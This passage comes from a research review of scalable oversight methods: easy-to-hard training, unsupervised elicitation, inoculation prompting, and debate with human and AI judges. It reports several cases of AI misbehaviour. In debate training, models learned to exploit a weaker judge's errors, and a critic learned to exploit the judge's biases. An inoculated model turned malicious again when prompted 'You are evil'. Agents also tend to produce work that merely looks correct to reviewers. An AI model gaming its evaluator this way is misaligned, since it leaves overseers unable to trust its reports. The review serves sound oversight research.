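Even a perfect score in this experiment would be weak evidence about how the methods handle errors that the student knows about. Pretraining gave the student little reason to learn how one particular 0.5-billion-parameter model goes wrong, so many of the supervisor's mistakes may have looked like noise to it. A student supervised by people would start out knowing much more about its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found near-zero scores when students could read the supervisor's verdict, which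 suggests that this knowledge could make a large difference. It would be worth testing the new methods under the same condition.

### Training only on easy tasks

If overseers are reliable on easy tasks but not on hard ones, a developer can train the model only on the easy tasks and rely on easy-to-hard generalization, where the skill carries over to the hard ones. This avoids rewarding wrong answers, but the model gets no guidance on the hard tasks, where correct answers matter most.

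Burns and colleagues tried this on chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. They trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, though including harder examples generally raised accuracy further.

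The method also depends on knowing which tasks are easy. Annotators who share a misconception from an old textbook would probably consider the affected questions easy and add their wrong answers to the supposedly reliable training set.

### Training without labels

Unsupervised elicitation goes further and uses no outside labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a dataset itself, and then train the model on those labels. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for the set of labels with the highest score

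U = αP − I.

P measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. P is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept that the model understands. Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the algorithm needs I as well. For example, I counts a contradiction when two solutions to the same mathematics problem are both labelled "true" but give different answers.

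The search usually starts from about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label the model considers most likely, and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

On tests of truthfulness and mathematical correctness, the unsupervised method worked as well as training on correct labels. The researchers also tested it on a task people do badly, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time on the test set, while the unsupervised method reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels. Learning from the annotators' labels would have been difficult, since only 53.8% of those in the training set were right.

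Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another reward model assigned these scores, so they are themselves a proxy and could hide errors that it shares with the first.

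The researchers also designed a task to make the method fail. They decided that a poem was better if it mentioned the sun, then asked the model to pick the better of two poems without telling it about this preference. The model did no better than guessing. An unsupervised method can only find concepts that the model already associates with the task, so it can't learn a preference that nobody has expressed.

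### Finding something other than the truth

A model could fail more seriously by finding the wrong concept and applying it consistently. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by adding distractions to mathematics problems. The model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution, and one of the two, picked at random, had an extra feature. The paper compared prompting methods with probes of the model's internal activity. Some of these were unsupervised, and one learned from the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

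| Feature added to one solution | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| The prompt says that a character agrees with it | fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | stayed within 2 points |

The most damaging feature in Canavan and colleagues' experiments was someone's stated opinion, which pulled most methods away from the right answer. Similarly, the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments stopped improving on their supervisor once the prompt stated its verdict. Training had rewarded those students for agreeing with the supervisor, but Canavan and colleagues saw the effect without such a reward. Removing the overseer's labels may therefore not be enough to remove the influence of what people believe.

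A similar problem appeared with political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, the methods had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. Scores measured how well each method ranked malicious sequences against safe ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The easy-to-hard probe scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. No other method exceeded 0.75 on either model.

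The researchers tried two remedies. The first combined many unsupervised probes, in the hope that at least some of them tracked the truth. The second mixed unsupervised training with training on easy tasks to rule out irrelevant concepts. Each helped in some tests but not reliably. On the political statements, only combining probes built from the main directions of variation in the model's activity tracked accuracy more closely than political leaning.

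These tests left out methods that retrain the whole model, and some of the datasets were artificial, so the results may be a poor guide to how Internal Coherence Maximization would perform when combined with full training. But a developer would use such methods where correct labels don't exist, and there a model that had learned the wrong concept could look as coherent as one that had learned the right one.

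### Changing the prompt instead of the signal

A developer can also keep the flawed training signal and change the prompt used during training. Evaluation-conditioned training describes the evaluator in the prompt. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, then leaves out the request when people use the model. The idea is that if the model learns to misbehave on request, training should change its behaviour less when there is no request.

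*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a test with insecure code. Training on such code can make a model malicious in ways unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers trained a model on insecure code with a system prompt that told it it was a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, the model showed no wider malice when it had no system prompt or one that called it helpful and honest. However, the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the malice back. Prompts about writing code also brought some of it back, including one that told the model it wrote secure code.

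So the training had made the behaviour depend on the prompt without removing it, and ordinary-looking prompts could still trigger it. Applying the method to an overseer's errors would also require someone to describe those errors in the training prompt. That is easy enough for flattery, but nobody will know to describe a mistake that all the overseers make and none has noticed.

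## Whether debate can correct the overseer

The methods in the previous section don't change the overseer's judgment. Debate is meant to improve it by having a second AI system look for faults in the first one's answer before the overseer decides. If this works, a verdict reached after a debate is a more accurate proxy than R, as Anthropic wants R′ to be.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, introduced the method as a game between two AI systems:

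1. Both systems see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner earns reward at the loser's expense, and training adjusts both systems to win more often.

One model can play both sides. After training, the developer can take its answers without running a debate.

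The method depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, both systems tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither system can do better by changing only its own strategy.

In the earlier example, debate seems more likely to fix the annotators' tendency to trust confident derivations than their textbook misconception. An opponent can point to the faulty step in a derivation, and checking one step is easier than checking the whole derivation. To correct the misconception, the opponent has to talk the annotators out of something they believe while the other system defends it.

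Debate can also make a long argument short enough to judge. Suppose two systems disagree about the sum of 1,024 handwritten digits. The first gives a subtotal for each half, the second picks the half it thinks is wrong, and they repeat this until one digit remains. After ten rounds, the judge has checked ten small additions and one digit. But if the judge reads crossed sevens as ones, the first system can count a crossed seven as a one and understate the sum by 6. The second system will trace the error to that digit, but the judge will still side with the first.

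This procedure can fail when an argument is obfuscated, meaning that both systems can detect that there is a flaw somewhere but neither has the computing power to find it. A dishonest system can then escape refutation. Newer protocols try to prevent this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents one with worst-case guarantees for problems that are sufficiently stable, meaning that small changes in the inputs don't change the answer. It also proves that the protocol is in a sense the best possible unless one assumes more about the structure of the human judgments. Such guarantees are about reproducing the result of a much longer examination by the same judge, so they don't show that the judge is right.

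### Limiting the judge's errors

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) treat the judge's accuracy as a separate problem. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their safety case, written at UK AISI, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They argue that debate training could keep the share of wrong outputs below some limit, and that a few wrong outputs could not cause a disaster in this setting.

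They expect the judge's random errors to average out over the course of training, so they worry only about the systematic ones. A developer would have to show that systematic errors stay small, both in the human judges and in the AI model that simulates them during training. Some evidence could come from trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, but judges who do well on those may do worse on other questions. Where nobody knows the answers, developers can check for known biases but may miss unknown ones.

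It is also unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. Their suggested remedies include letting debaters block the kinds of claims people tend to get wrong.

### A protocol that allows for wrong answers

Irving (2025) develops a similar idea in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He says he was motivated by the safety case sketch and Anthropic's research agenda, which both describe systematic human error as a weak point for debate.

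Irving treats the human as an oracle, a source that the debate can consult by asking questions. He assumes that the oracle gives wrong answers to at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. For a question x drawn from a distribution μ,

Pr(the human is wrong about x) ≤ ε.

One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the human is asked one of them, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such ε-fraction of errors.

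This protects against false statements because Bob can correct the answers that the human gets wrong, so Alice's case fails if it depends on those mistakes. But Bob can also overwrite correct answers to defeat true statements. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. He can always defeat an argument that depends on a single answer. An argument that needs a majority of 500 answers still succeeds, even if the human gets another 100 of them wrong, because 300 right answers remain. The protocol therefore produces fewer false positives at the expense of more false negatives, and false positives did more damage in the arithmetic experiments.

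Bob could not write out his list in practice, because there are too many possible questions. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up. The developer can sample questions from μ to check that the copy doesn't claim more than its share. But the copy would need to have thought out a great deal in advance, and Irving is not sure how to avoid this.

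The choice of μ is a more basic problem. It could describe the questions that people normally answer or the questions that trained debaters ask them, and these may be very different. A person might be wrong about only one normal question in a hundred, but debaters could learn to ask mostly questions that the person gets wrong. The citation grader in the earlier example became less accurate in much the same way. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they may not know the distribution of questions that people normally answer. With either choice, the limit on the human's errors is still an assumption.

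The computer engineer Wei Dai raised two objections in a comment on the post. The first is that experiments can't verify ε, because many important questions have no known right answers to compare with the human's. Irving replied with two partial solutions. If larger teams with more expertise and time give more accurate answers, developers who know μ can use those answers to roughly estimate ε. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that the second option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε at which the system still makes progress, which may still be smaller than the human's real error rate.

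Dai's other objection is that many true statements may have no argument robust enough to win. He imagines a debate about one computer program, T, with the human replaced by an oracle that knows whether any program halts. If μ weights all programs equally, those that bear on T are a tiny fraction, so Bob can overwrite the oracle's answers about all of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai is not sure how closely the analogy fits, and Irving's reply doesn't address it. Defining μ over only the questions that bear on T would stop Bob from overwriting them all, but the human would then have to be reliable on a narrow set of questions that the debaters can partly choose.

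Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that human error needs a more complex theory. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, for instance, and manipulation can produce very predictable ones. If debaters can cause errors, ε is not a fixed property of the judge.

### How people judge debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether how an argument is presented can sway a judge. In each debate about a detective story, one AI debater accused the guilty suspect and the other accused an innocent one. In most debates, one debater argued in a style meant to exploit a known human bias, while keeping to the facts of the story. The researchers tried four such styles, each on both the right and the wrong side. Each of the 369 participants read one of the 68 debates and judged which suspect was guilty.

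The biased presentation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way, so an arbitrary change of style would probably have less effect. They did not train their debaters, and training could select for persuasive styles much more strongly than this filter did.

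Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side with the biased presentation. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so noticing the manipulation may partly protect people from it.

Speaking order appeared to matter more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and within each one the same side always spoke first, so some of the gap may come from the stories. Overall, judges seem to have done little better than guessing. The study had no group that judged the cases without a debate, so it can't show whether debate helped or hurt.

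Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose little-known scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about them. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer, did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

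This is some evidence that debate can help with errors like the textbook misconception. But the final accuracy is modest for a question with two possible answers, and part of the rise may be chance, since people who start below 50% would move closer to 50% just by guessing again. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant.

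An overseer may also know which answer the AI system favours and expect it to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of this situation. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could consult an AI system that they knew was right most of the time. Half first read the system's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This group got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the AI system alone. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis they improved it on the questions where the system was wrong.

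In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They saw the AI system's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes on online research. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to check. The suggestions made no significant difference, as the group that received them got 73% of the questions right and the other group got 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants took support for any one of the answer's claims as support for its conclusion. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing an AI answer also got 73% right. In the version published in 2026, the researchers caution that their failure to find a benefit applies only to these simple protocols.

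### When a critic helps a weaker AI judge

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so AI models would probably judge most debates in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The stronger model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its answer. In debates, a critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the weaker model decided whether the answer was right. The comparison condition, consultancy, had no critic.

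The table shows the change in the judge's score, which weights right and wrong answers equally so that a judge can't score well by approving everything. It also shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves, based on a review of transcripts.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Verdicts checked, consultancy | Verdicts checked, debate |
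|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before.

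Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of checking them. Because both conditions failed in the same pairings, and there were only five pairings in total, the study can't show how much each condition matters. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

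### Training a model through debate

Elasky and colleagues measured the accuracy of the verdicts but did not train a model on them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker Gemini judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Rewarding correct answers directly gave a peak of 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower, which may account for some of the delay in reward hacking, though it doesn't obviously explain the higher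 peak.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs it learned to win almost every debate by exploiting one of the judge's biases, until the researchers limited the length of its critiques. Limits of up to 150 words worked, but they can prevent a critic from explaining a real flaw properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The length limit targeted a bias the researchers had noticed, and developers may not notice every bias that a critic can find.

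Adding judges seems to improve accuracy more when the judges are people than when they are AI models. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of human judges from 45.8% to 65.3%, while no way of combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy. This may be because AI judges share errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that copies of the same AI judge make highly correlated errors, and that mixing model families did not make the errors independent.

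### Mistakes that reviewers miss

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next model is safe. Even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work, training on human approval rewards them for research that looks correct to reviewers. The mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, so finding few mistakes would be weak evidence that there are few. Agents with the same weights and training data would also tend to make the same mistakes, and human reviewers share biases too.

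Debate can split a difficult question into smaller ones, but some of these will still require judgment. For example, experts may disagree about how well the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. Splitting the question helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this holds for AI safety research.

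They also argue that existing oversight protocols, including debate, have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on a single assumption, and are wrong exactly when it is false, the chance is 10%. In the second case, a judge who correctly gives each paper a 10% chance of error, but treats the errors as independent, would be far too confident that the model is safe.
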